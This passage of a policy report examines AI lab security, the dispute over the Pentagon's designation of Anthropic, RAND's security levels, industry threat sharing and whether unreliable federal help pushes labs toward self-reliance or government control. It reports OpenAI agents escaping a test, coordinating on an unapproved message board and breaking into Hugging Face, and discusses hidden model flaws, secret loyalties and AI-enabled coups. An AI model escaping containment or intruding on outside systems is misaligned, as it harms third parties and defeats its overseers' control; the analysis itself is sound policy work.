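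Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words like "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor honestly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

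On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

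### When influence over a model counts as a risk

The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI lab. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. A lab decides during training what its model will refuse to do, and the next version may refuse more. The majority said Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because the definition covers a company's actions regardless of motive.

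Anthropic replied that it has no remote off switch. Once a model is running on a military system, the company can't change it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this in California and dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. It still worried that a future version could contain a hidden flaw. The appeals judges found this concern sufficient because the military will eventually need newer models.

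This worry is reasonable, since testing can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. But it applies equally to OpenAI, Google and every other lab, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If every supplier could meet the definition, officials have wide discretion over which one to designate. CCIA, a technology industry group that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors.

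Before ordering an exclusion, an agency head must still find in writing that it is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available, and a court can review the decision. The majority also relied on facts specific to Anthropic, so the ruling doesn't make every lab a risk. One of those facts wouldn't apply to a lab that accepted "all lawful uses", but the lab would still control how it trains its next model.

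The heads of other agencies can also use the 2018 law. In principle, a secretary of homeland security could use it against a lab that CISA is helping, if DHS or its contractors buy the lab's products. A lab with no federal customers, direct or indirect, would lose little from such an exclusion.

Security work can require changes to a model. If a lab discovers that foreign hackers have found a way around its safeguards, it might want to release a version that refuses more requests. Officials who depend on the model might welcome the fix, or they might think the supplier is taking away a function they need. A lab with military customers would be wise to specify in its contract how quickly it can make such changes and who has to approve them.

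### Security cooperation during the dispute

Anthropic and the government kept working together on cybersecurity. According to Lin, whose account largely follows a declaration by an Anthropic executive, the company briefed senior officials before sharing its Mythos model with outsiders in April. Anthropic later gave government partners access and offered national security customers free help securing critical software. Amodei discussed further cooperation with senior White House officials on April 17. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the NSA started using Mythos around then, although NASA had cut off at least some Anthropic services weeks earlier.

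Lin took this cooperation as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its models. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because an agency could reasonably trust a supplier with scanning software but not with combat. If Mythos refuses to scan a program for flaws, the NSA loses some time, whereas a refusal in combat could get people killed.

Trump's order reached civilian agencies involved in cyber defense. In early March, DHS leaders called for blocking Anthropic's tools for all department users, which would include CISA. Treasury, which would lead Gold Eagle a few months later, removed the company's models within a week. Lin's March injunction lifted the order well before CISA received Mythos in June, and there is no evidence that the ban caused the agency's long wait.

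In most of the documented cooperation, Anthropic was helping the government. No public record shows whether an agency warned the company about an intruder during the dispute or withheld such a warning. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, joined the September advisory on distillation, so the designation did not stop it from publicly addressing a threat to Anthropic.

The dispute could still make labs more careful about what they tell officials. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic included a memo by Michael, the official who was negotiating with the company, that cited an executive's question to a contractor. Michael is now responsible for the planned system for labs to warn the government about their own breaches.

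## What AI labs do for their own security

An AI lab can vet its staff, isolate the computers that hold its model weights, hire people to look for intruders, and trade warnings with other labs, all without telling officials anything. These measures stop many attackers, but probably not the best foreign intelligence services. They also do little to stop a lab's own leaders from misusing its models.

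### RAND's five security levels

People usually judge a lab's security by the five levels that the research organization RAND set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
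| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL5, a lab would keep its weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, supervise everyone with physical access, and maintain eight independent layers of security. It would also have to accept inconveniences, such as engineers being unable to plug in an outside device to fix an urgent fault.

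RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The roughly 30 experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. They also disagreed about whether a lab had to limit access to its weights to a few dozen people at most. The levels are therefore a rough guide, and a lab that meets every SL5 requirement could still have its weights stolen.

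Later work has turned the top level, SL5, into more detailed plans. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft for a nonprofit task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building for running finished models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The design does not solve the harder problem of training a new model under the same restrictions.

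### What a lab can build or buy

The task force's draft shows what strict staff vetting would look like at a private company. Every employee would fill out a background form modeled on the government's form for security clearances. The lab would also interview candidates and their references for the two most sensitive of five tiers. It would rescreen staff every 13 to 18 months, depending on the tier. Nobody could be alone in a room with access to the model weights.

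According to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), some labs had reportedly begun vetting staff to prevent theft, but few details were public.

Thiergart and colleagues propose protecting model weights by putting a lab's research computers on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in a smaller "enclave" within that network, and the hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Because weights are very large, this limit would slow a thief down. Copying a two-terabyte model at one megabit per second, for example, would take about six months. The same limit would make it hard to train one model across several sites, since they would have to exchange large amounts of data on encrypted drives.

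A lab also needs people who notice when something is wrong. Google can afford its own threat intelligence group. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) said the group defends the company, its users and its customers. Google and Microsoft also have their own red teams, staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to hire outside testers for some of this work in 2025.

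After a break-in, a lab can hire specialists to find out what happened. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists outside lawyers, forensic consultants and cybersecurity contractors among those who might help. The Forum advises labs to build these relationships before they need them.

Labs also publish reports on hackers who misuse their models. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, drew on such reports from Google and Anthropic when he told Congress that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents in cyberattacks (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The reports give governments and other companies information that only the lab has, because the attackers were its users. But the lab decides what to publish, and it can't see what attackers do with models they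 run on their own computers.

### What labs have promised

Labs have publicly committed to security well below SL5. IFP, a Washington think tank, criticized Google DeepMind's 2025 plan to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. It also criticized OpenAI for making no commitment, as of 2025, to specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on different security standards, which makes their commitments hard to compare.

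Both assessments are more than a year old, and several labs have since promised independent audits in the September 2026 commitment. The SL5 draft lists Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief among its contributors, but that doesn't commit either company to following it. The task force's target dates suggest that SL5 is still years away.

### Which federal help money could replace

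A rich lab could buy substitutes for some of the government's help in reaching SL5, so *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is too broad in claiming that only the government has the powers and capabilities that SL5 requires.

| Federal help | Could a lab buy a substitute? |
|---|---|
| A highly secure data center | Mostly, but it would take years |
| Checks on staff | In part, without access to government databases |
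| Simulated attacks | In part, without classified methods |
| Warnings about foreign spies' plans | Mostly not |
| Arrests, sanctions and diplomacy | No |

The SL5 draft adapts the government's building rules for private labs, although *AI Security Priorities* gives isolated facilities at secure locations as an example of something only the government can provide. The main obstacles are time and money. Chipmakers have to design stronger protections into AI chips years before a lab can buy them. IFP put the cost of full-scale SL5 data centers at tens of billions of dollars and thought they were unlikely to be built without government support. The largest AI companies already spend that much on ordinary data centers, so they could probably pay for SL5 if they thought it was worth it.

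AI labs may not think better security is worth the cost. A lab bears the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to the public, and a competitor that spends less can move faster. This is a good argument for the government to subsidize or require security, but it doesn't show that a lab would be unable to build Security Level 5 (SL5) on its own.

Staff vetting is harder to replace. A private investigator can check a candidate's references and court records but can't search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign spy agency. Mitch and colleagues suggest that labs could submit names to the government and get back a pass or fail. A similar government program for chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism, but Congress let the law behind it expire in 2023, so this kind of help can lapse too. Full security clearances require US citizenship, which many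 AI researchers don't have.

Labs can buy part of what government red teams offer. CISA once spent eight months testing one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. A lab could pay for a longer test, but it could not buy the classified intelligence that lets some government testers closely imitate Chinese or Russian hackers. That gap has probably narrowed now that labs' own models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, are so good at finding flaws. CISA's red team also became less available when it lost staff in early 2025.

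Warnings about foreign plans are the hardest government help for a lab to replace, because a lab can't legally tap a foreign intelligence service's phones. But it can buy lists of malicious addresses from security companies. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shared too much of this routine data and too little analysis that could help executives decide how much to spend on security. If that is typical, labs could do without much of what the government now sends them, but they would still need the intelligence they most want, such as warnings about foreign plans.

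### Sharing among the labs

A lab can get some warnings from its competitors. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to their models, flaws in them, and dangerous capabilities. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Threats include suspected attackers and threat indicators. Flaws include jailbreaks and ways to corrupt training data. Dangerous capabilities include helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting attacks or improving safeguards. A lab that learned about a rival's jailbreak could test its own model for the same weakness but could not use the information to build a better coding assistant.

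*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that Frontier Model Forum members have exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. The group says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has not published counts or examples that would let outsiders check, and it has an interest in showing that its program works. Still, the members' sharing agreement has lasted through both lapses of the 2015 information-sharing law.

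The agreement originally covered only members, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It left out smaller developers, the hospitals and utilities that use the models, and xAI and Nvidia, which both signed the September commitment. In February 2026 the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies.

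The Forum built its own legal and technical system to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Contracts can limit how others use a company's information, but they can't give the company immunity from antitrust suits. The 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law provides some immunity when it is in force, but it may not cover jailbreaks unrelated to hacking.

This uncertainty seems to have discouraged companies from talking to each other. Legis1 reported that Meserole complained that antitrust limits had prevented even basic industry conversations about countering distillation. In his testimony, he asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law, export control law, and when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. He wanted officials to improve existing channels before creating new ones, a position that also favors his own group.

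In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, from Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an antitrust exemption for companies that share information about AI security risks in good faith. It would also have let them coordinate to reduce those risks, including through delays. A separate bill on the subject went to the House Judiciary Committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9914* (2026). An exemption would make private sharing easier, but the labs would still depend on Congress for legal protection.

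### What the industry asks of governments

On August 27, 2026, more than 100 companies and organizations published an open letter on cyber defense, warning that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several financial companies and security firms such as CrowdStrike (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*).

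The letter in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urges governments to share useful threat intelligence, coordinate the response to attacks, and pay for the defense of essential services that lack staff or money. It also asks them to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI, along with people to help them use it. The letter also wants governments to "impose costs on attackers", which private companies have few legal ways to do.

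The signers want AI companies to contribute models, money and training, but the letter includes no amounts or deadlines. The signers also don't ask governments to protect the labs or their model weights. The labs may feel able to protect themselves, or they may have thought that asking for help themselves would weaken their appeal on behalf of hospitals. Either way, the letter is better evidence that labs want a capable government to protect everyone else than that they want help themselves.

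### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. The agents had reached the internet more than four days before the main attack, and at least one had entered Hugging Face's systems about two and a half days before it.

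Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had used its own AI to detect and analyze it. The intruders reached some internal data and several credentials. Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reported that Hugging Face's AI tools reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in hours instead of days. The company also hired outside forensic experts and notified law enforcement.

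It is unclear what federal agencies did next. They may have acted, since investigators rarely discuss open cases. Public evidence shows that the victim could find the intruders and reconstruct much of the attack with its own tools and hired help.

Hugging Face could not explain on its own why the agents had attacked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21 and then contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack. OpenAI also let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), described agents coordinating on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 agents joined the attack.

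OpenAI could redact the report, but the researchers wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models. The Decoder reported that METR has since called for outside investigators to have much more access after such incidents. Investigators would be able to run the models, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data. Offering this access is voluntary, so a lab can refuse or set the terms.

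The attack also shows that a lab's security problems can start inside the lab and harm outsiders. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that labs could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments. An isolated network might have stopped these agents from reaching Hugging Face, but labs usually build such networks to keep spies out and protect their own property. They have less commercial reason to pay to protect outsiders from their experiments.

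### Two incidents in October

In October, researchers from the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The researchers said the breach took less than 12 hours and gave them access to salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking its rules for outside testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

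Cathedral investigated the weakness by exploiting it, and Anthropic assessed the damage. It is unclear whether Anthropic's security team noticed the agents before Cathedral told the company, or whether any federal agency was involved. If Anthropic's account is right, the most valuable assets were safe, although an outsider reached less protected systems. But a spy could use salary records and internal messages to identify a useful employee to bribe.

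In the other case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested*, 2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. It is not clear who found the device or which agencies investigated. OpenAI could search its own rooms and fire an employee, but only law enforcement could arrest a suspect or force one to hand over a phone.

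A hidden recorder can also get around the defenses that protect weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some research secrets. Limiting the speed of data connections would not prevent this. A lab has to rely on vetting, searches for recording devices, and telling fewer people about its plans, which can slow the research it is trying to protect.

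### Developers that can't afford this

A small AI developer can't afford most of these defenses. A secure building or a round-the-clock security team costs nearly as much for a company of 50 people as for one of 500. Classified briefings require facilities that newer labs may not have, whereas Google already handles classified data.

Small developers have some cheaper options, such as renting computers from a large cloud provider that pays for guards and secure buildings, and keeping an incident response firm on call. Hugging Face's quick analysis suggests that AI may also let a small security team do work that used to require a large one. But the same tools help attackers, and someone still has to act on what the AI finds.

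CISA's services matter more to these companies than to Google. The agency has offered free red team tests to private organizations, and a small lab might not be able to replace that help after the cuts, though a large one could. Small developers also had no access to the Forum's information unless its members extended the agreement. A weak supplier can endanger a large lab too, as Cathedral's route into Anthropic shows.

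### Misuse from inside

Labs design their security programs mainly to prevent theft, but a lab's leaders could misuse a model without stealing it. For example, a chief executive could order staff to use an unreleased model to hack a competitor, or to train a public model to secretly favor the executive's interests. There is no known case of this, but the temptation will grow as models become more capable.

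Some measures against spies would also help here. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models and calls for close monitoring of the staff who handle the weights. These measures make it harder for a rogue employee to act alone. They are less useful against an executive who can give orders to both approvers and to whoever reads the monitoring logs.

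The draft also lets a lab's own security chief certify that its facilities meet the standard. This is convenient and keeps the government out of the lab, but the security chief's job may depend on the people who most need oversight.

The industry's other arrangements don't fill this gap. Labs' threat reports deal mainly with outside users. Under the Forum's agreement, a lab whose leaders were misusing a model would have to report itself. OpenAI invited outsiders in after the Hugging Face attack, but executives who had ordered an attack would have little reason to do the same.

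More federal help of the usual kind would not solve the problem either. The NSA and CISA look mainly for outside attackers, and Mitch and colleagues warn that government vetting may miss employees who are careless or motivated by money. They outline mandatory security rules that would include protected channels for whistleblowers, which their summary of an industry-run alternative does not mention. The audits promised in September might also help if the auditors can see how executives use unreleased models and report their findings to someone outside the company.

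## Does unreliable help lead to self-reliance or to government control?

An AI lab that can't count on CISA might build more of its own defenses, or it might accept closer ties to government to get steadier help. Each prediction depends on several premises, and the cases from 2025 and 2026 support some much better than others.

### The argument for self-reliance

1. Federal cyber help has become unpredictable.
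2. AI labs depended on that help, so losing it leaves a gap in their defenses.
3. Labs can afford substitutes for most of it.
4. A company that can't predict a service, but can afford a substitute, will pay for the substitute.
5. Unreliable help therefore makes labs more self-reliant.

There is strong evidence that federal help became unpredictable, at least at CISA. The agency lost about a third of its staff, the JCDC lost most of its contractors, the 2015 information-sharing law lapsed twice, DHS ended CIPAC, and the AI-ISAC has not visibly opened. The NSA is a partial exception. It mostly escaped steep cuts, though it went through a political purge of its leadership in 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

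It is less clear that AI labs depended on the help. The end of CIPAC and the delay of the AI-ISAC had little effect on them. The strongest evidence of dependence is that OpenAI took part in the JCDC's first AI exercise, but there is no public record of a lab using the JCDC in a real emergency. If a lab rarely called CISA, it has little help to replace.

The attack on Hugging Face supports the claim that companies can afford substitutes for federal help, since the company found the intruders with its own tools and hired experts. The labs' private sharing agreement also supports it. But small developers can't afford substitutes, and no lab can buy a good substitute for foreign intelligence. Gold Eagle and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic aren't evidence either way, because Gold Eagle mainly helps repair flaws in widely used software and the dispute was about the terms of a sale.

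The fourth premise has the least support, since there is no public example of a lab adding a defense because federal help had failed. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share threat information in March 2025, before most of the CISA departures and six months before the sharing law first lapsed. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, formed while DHS had no replacement for CIPAC, fits the premise better, but it represents infrastructure operators rather than labs.

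Unreliable help can also make self-reliance harder. When the information-sharing law lapses, labs lose antitrust protection for warning each other about threats and legal protection for reporting them to CISA. A lab could then get less help from both the government and its competitors.

### The argument for government control

1. Only a state can provide some of the protection that labs need.
2. A lab can't plan its security around protection that may stop next month, so it needs a stable supply.
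3. A binding partnership can make the supply stable.
4. The government will ask for control over the lab's models in return, and the lab will agree.
5. Unreliable help therefore leads to government control.

The arrest of the OpenAI engineer and the federal judgment about Beijing's knowledge of distillation show that the first premise is sound. The Hugging Face attack doesn't count against it, because the intruders were another company's runaway agents, not foreign spies.

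Labs do want better intelligence from the government. In March 2025, Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels between labs and intelligence agencies, according to *Anthropic's recommendations to OSTP*, a forum summary of its proposals to the White House science office. But the company compared these channels to the sharing centers in other industries, which are voluntary, and nothing in the summary suggests that it would have accepted a binding arrangement to get them.

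A binding partnership may not be stable either. Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon collapsed after seven months. The contract that staffed the JCDC expired while a renewal request waited for approval. The partnerships in NSPM-11, the June 2026 White House memorandum, could bind a lab much more tightly than they bind the government, whose help depends on funding from Congress.

Officials have also sought control without offering protection in exchange. The Pentagon made its demands of Anthropic as the company's customer. Under the unpublished framework for testing new models, labs give the government early access, but officials have not publicly promised them threat intelligence. NSPM-11 comes closest to the predicted bargain because it covers both security help and control over models, though only the help is optional.

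Officials already had other ways to influence labs. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration's power to impose export controls and cancel contracts would have been just as great with a fully staffed CISA.

Labs have responded in different ways. OpenAI accepted limits on a launch and made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms but gave the NSA access to Mythos. Neither company publicly said it made its choice in exchange for protection.

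### Both at once, or help from another agency

A lab can build stronger defenses while giving the government more influence. Anthropic found distillation campaigns on its own and shared Mythos with the NSA. OpenAI invited private investigators to study the Hugging Face attack and let the government review its Astra model.

Self-reliance and government control can each make the other easier. A lab with vetted staff and secure buildings is better able to receive classified warnings, and the government may trust it with more sensitive work. That work can pay for more security. But the same investments would make sense for a lab that only wanted to keep out spies, so the fact that a lab does both doesn't prove that unreliable help caused either.

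A different agency could also take over from CISA while the help stays voluntary. Gold Eagle, which Treasury leads, is the clearest example. *After Mythos*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed going further by making the office of the director of national intelligence a central point for information on AI risks. That office would collect classified intelligence, while the Commerce Department's AI center would contribute reports from industry and outside tests. The institute argued that early access to a powerful model helps defenders only if agencies quickly share what the model finds.

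In October, Trump chose the intelligence director to lead the AI task force, which partly resembles this proposal. But the reporting system the task force has announced is for labs to warn the government. The proposal would help labs more if the government also shared information with them.

A new lead agency doesn't guarantee lasting help. If Treasury's interest faded, labs would face the same problem they had with CISA.

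### Did better models cause the agreements?

The 2026 agreements may have little to do with CISA. AI models became much better at hacking, and labs had serious incidents of their own. Either development could have brought companies and officials together.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI begin government testing of their models |
| March 2025 | Both labs send policy proposals to the White House |
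| April–May 2025 | About 600 CISA employees accept a second buyout offer |
| July 2025 | The JCDC loses most of its contractors |
| October 2025 | The sharing law lapses for the first time |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to government testing |
| June 2026 | Trump orders Gold Eagle and the testing framework |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
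| September 2026 | AI chief executives sign a safety commitment |

CISA's decline can't explain the first AI testing agreements, because the program began with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, before the 2025 cuts (Machine Herald, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, 2026). The August 2026 framework seems to extend that work, since Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

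The next group of labs signed agreements on May 5, 2026, about a year after most of the departures from CISA but only four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. If the loss of federal help had been the main cause, labs would probably have signed more agreements in the second half of 2025. The Brennan Center also describes the release of Mythos as part of the motive for Trump's June order.

The labs' own incidents are a weaker explanation. The Hugging Face attack could not have prompted the order, which came a month earlier, but it may have encouraged the September commitment and the task force's demand for prompt notice of breaches.

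The labs' policy submissions also suggest that their requests to the government did not stem from the CISA cuts. Anthropic (2025) sent its proposals on March 6, when the buyouts had barely begun. Ticong (2025), in *Anthropic Warns White House*, reported that the company based its call for stronger safeguards and classified information sharing on rapid progress in AI. After the White House published its AI Action Plan that July, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. The plan's order to create the AI-ISAC may therefore stem partly from a request Anthropic made before most of the staff departures at CISA.

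A week after Anthropic's proposal, OpenAI suggested a different bargain, in which companies would voluntarily share their models with the federal government in return for relief from state AI rules, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025). So a lab can have a commercial reason to give officials access to its models even if it expects no help with security.

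These submissions are too early to show what the labs thought in 2026. Companies that lobby an administration also have good reason not to complain about its staff cuts, so their silence on CISA is weak evidence that they didn't care.

CISA's decline probably affected which agencies took charge more than it affected whether the agreements happened. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help shape the response to Mythos. One person familiar with that response blamed a shortage of resources and leadership. But the underlying cause may be Trump's distrust of CISA, which could explain both the cuts and his preference for other agencies.

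### Who should control powerful AI?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the government will take charge of the most advanced AI whether or not labs ask for help. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. It would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and then superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans.

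His argument depends heavily on security. He expects superintelligence to determine military power, so China would make stealing it a top priority, and he thinks it is "probably impossible for a private company to get good enough security". Intelligence agencies would have to help vet and constantly monitor researchers, who might work in secure rooms and have less freedom to leave. The government would also have to protect the data centers physically.

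He also doubts that chief executives should command such a powerful technology. Democratic governments already control their militaries through laws, courts and a chain of command, which he trusts more than the internal rules of a startup. Labs could join the project without being literally nationalized, either by working under defense contracts, as Boeing does, or by merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture. He wants Congress involved and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Once the initial danger had passed, companies would develop civilian uses on their own.

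In the argument for government control above, labs trade control for reliable warnings. Aschenbrenner instead thinks evidence that China has infiltrated the labs could alarm Congress and officials into stepping in. If he is right, labs that want to stay independent should spend more on security even if the government never offers them anything.

Others share his view of the threat. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab. That would strengthen his case, but there is no public proof that it is true of every lab. As of December 2026, the labs haven't merged into a national project, although officials have become much more involved in their work.

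In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach points out a tension between Aschenbrenner's faith in the private sector and his support for what Dubach calls the largest peacetime nationalization in American history. Aschenbrenner's preference for contracts and joint ventures partly resolves this. The CISA cuts raise a harder problem for him, because he says the government will be needed "regardless of the Administration", but an administration can quickly drive out the people a security project depends on. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would be competent, and he acknowledges that its checks and balances have received little attention.

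*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns against a race for superintelligence of the kind Aschenbrenner expects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They argue that great powers would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project, perhaps first by hacking its data centers and then by bombing them. They call the resulting deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". They want the government to manage that deterrence, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and strengthen the country's competitive position.

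If they are right, making a lab's data center impossible for foreign states to hack would make it safer from theft, but might lead a frightened rival to consider a physical attack. The government would have to persuade other countries that it was protecting the labs without racing for dominance.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the theory into three claims and two conclusions and examines the grounds for them. The breakdown is useful because the theory can fail at several points. For example, a state unsure how close its rival is to superintelligence may not risk war by bombing a data center, or it may find out too late to stop the project.

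The research group Forethought is more concerned about a small group that already has access to the AI. Its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways such a group could seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems that obey only the leaders. Company insiders could build secret loyalties into models that the government later uses. Or a few people in a lab or government could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it for hacking, planning and persuasion.

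These dangers apply to both self-reliance and government control. A lab that keeps everyone out may leave its executives unchecked, and a secret government project could leave a few officials unchecked. Forethought therefore recommends rules on who can use a model for what, audits for hidden loyalties, access for several institutions, and government purchases from more than one supplier. People who accept this argument would worry about the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits on Claude, but they would also worry about leaving those limits entirely to one company.

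A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would also make it easier for AI systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with a lot of power and couldn't easily use other people to supervise it. This is a reason to take the coup scenario more seriously, even for someone mainly worried about AI escaping human control.

### Making help dependable without giving up control

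Congress could fund the most important services for several years at a time. A team that warns companies about intruders could then keep working through a government shutdown. One budget dispute can disrupt several programs at once, because the stopgap law that extended the sharing law to December 11, 2026 also extended two other programs to the same date (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). These are the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays to replace agencies' outdated technology, and the National Cybersecurity Protection System, which helps defend federal networks.

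Funding alone doesn't keep staff from leaving, as CISA's losses in 2025 showed. Congress could also set a minimum staff level and require notice to partners before a service ends, but an administration that disliked the program could still run it badly.

A permanent sharing law would let companies agree on ways to exchange data without having to check when the law expires. Doc McConnell, policy chief at the security company Finite State, called short renewals "counterproductive" in comments published by The IT Nerd. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that even the extension banks and utilities want would last only through 2035.

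But a permanent law could leave outdated definitions in place. The 2015 law already fits distillation and some jailbreaks poorly, and without a deadline, Congress would have less reason to fix it or reconsider its effect on privacy. Congress could make the legal protections permanent and still require a review every few years, so that companies would keep their protection even if lawmakers missed a review.

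Congress could address a different fear by barring officials who help a lab after a break-in from sharing what they learn with colleagues who might sue the company, negotiate its contracts or decide whether its next model is too dangerous. It could build on CIRCIA, which already limits how regulators can use incident reports.

The June order lets the NSA, an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator, decide which models count as covered (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The NSA may also be the agency that offers labs threat intelligence, so a lab that asks it for help could reveal something that affects how it judges the lab's models.

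A strict wall, though, could stop NSA staff investigating a break-in from warning anyone if they discovered that a model had begun attacking hospitals. The wall would need an exception for emergencies, but a vague exception for national security could cover almost anything.

If the government published its terms, a lab could see what it was agreeing to and compare its treatment with its competitors'. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and right want the White House to release its testing framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The government could publish the terms without revealing its hacking tests.

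Publishing the terms would not stop officials from making informal requests outside the rules. OpenAI complied with such a request before the framework existed, and a lab that fears export controls may also comply even if the published terms let it refuse.

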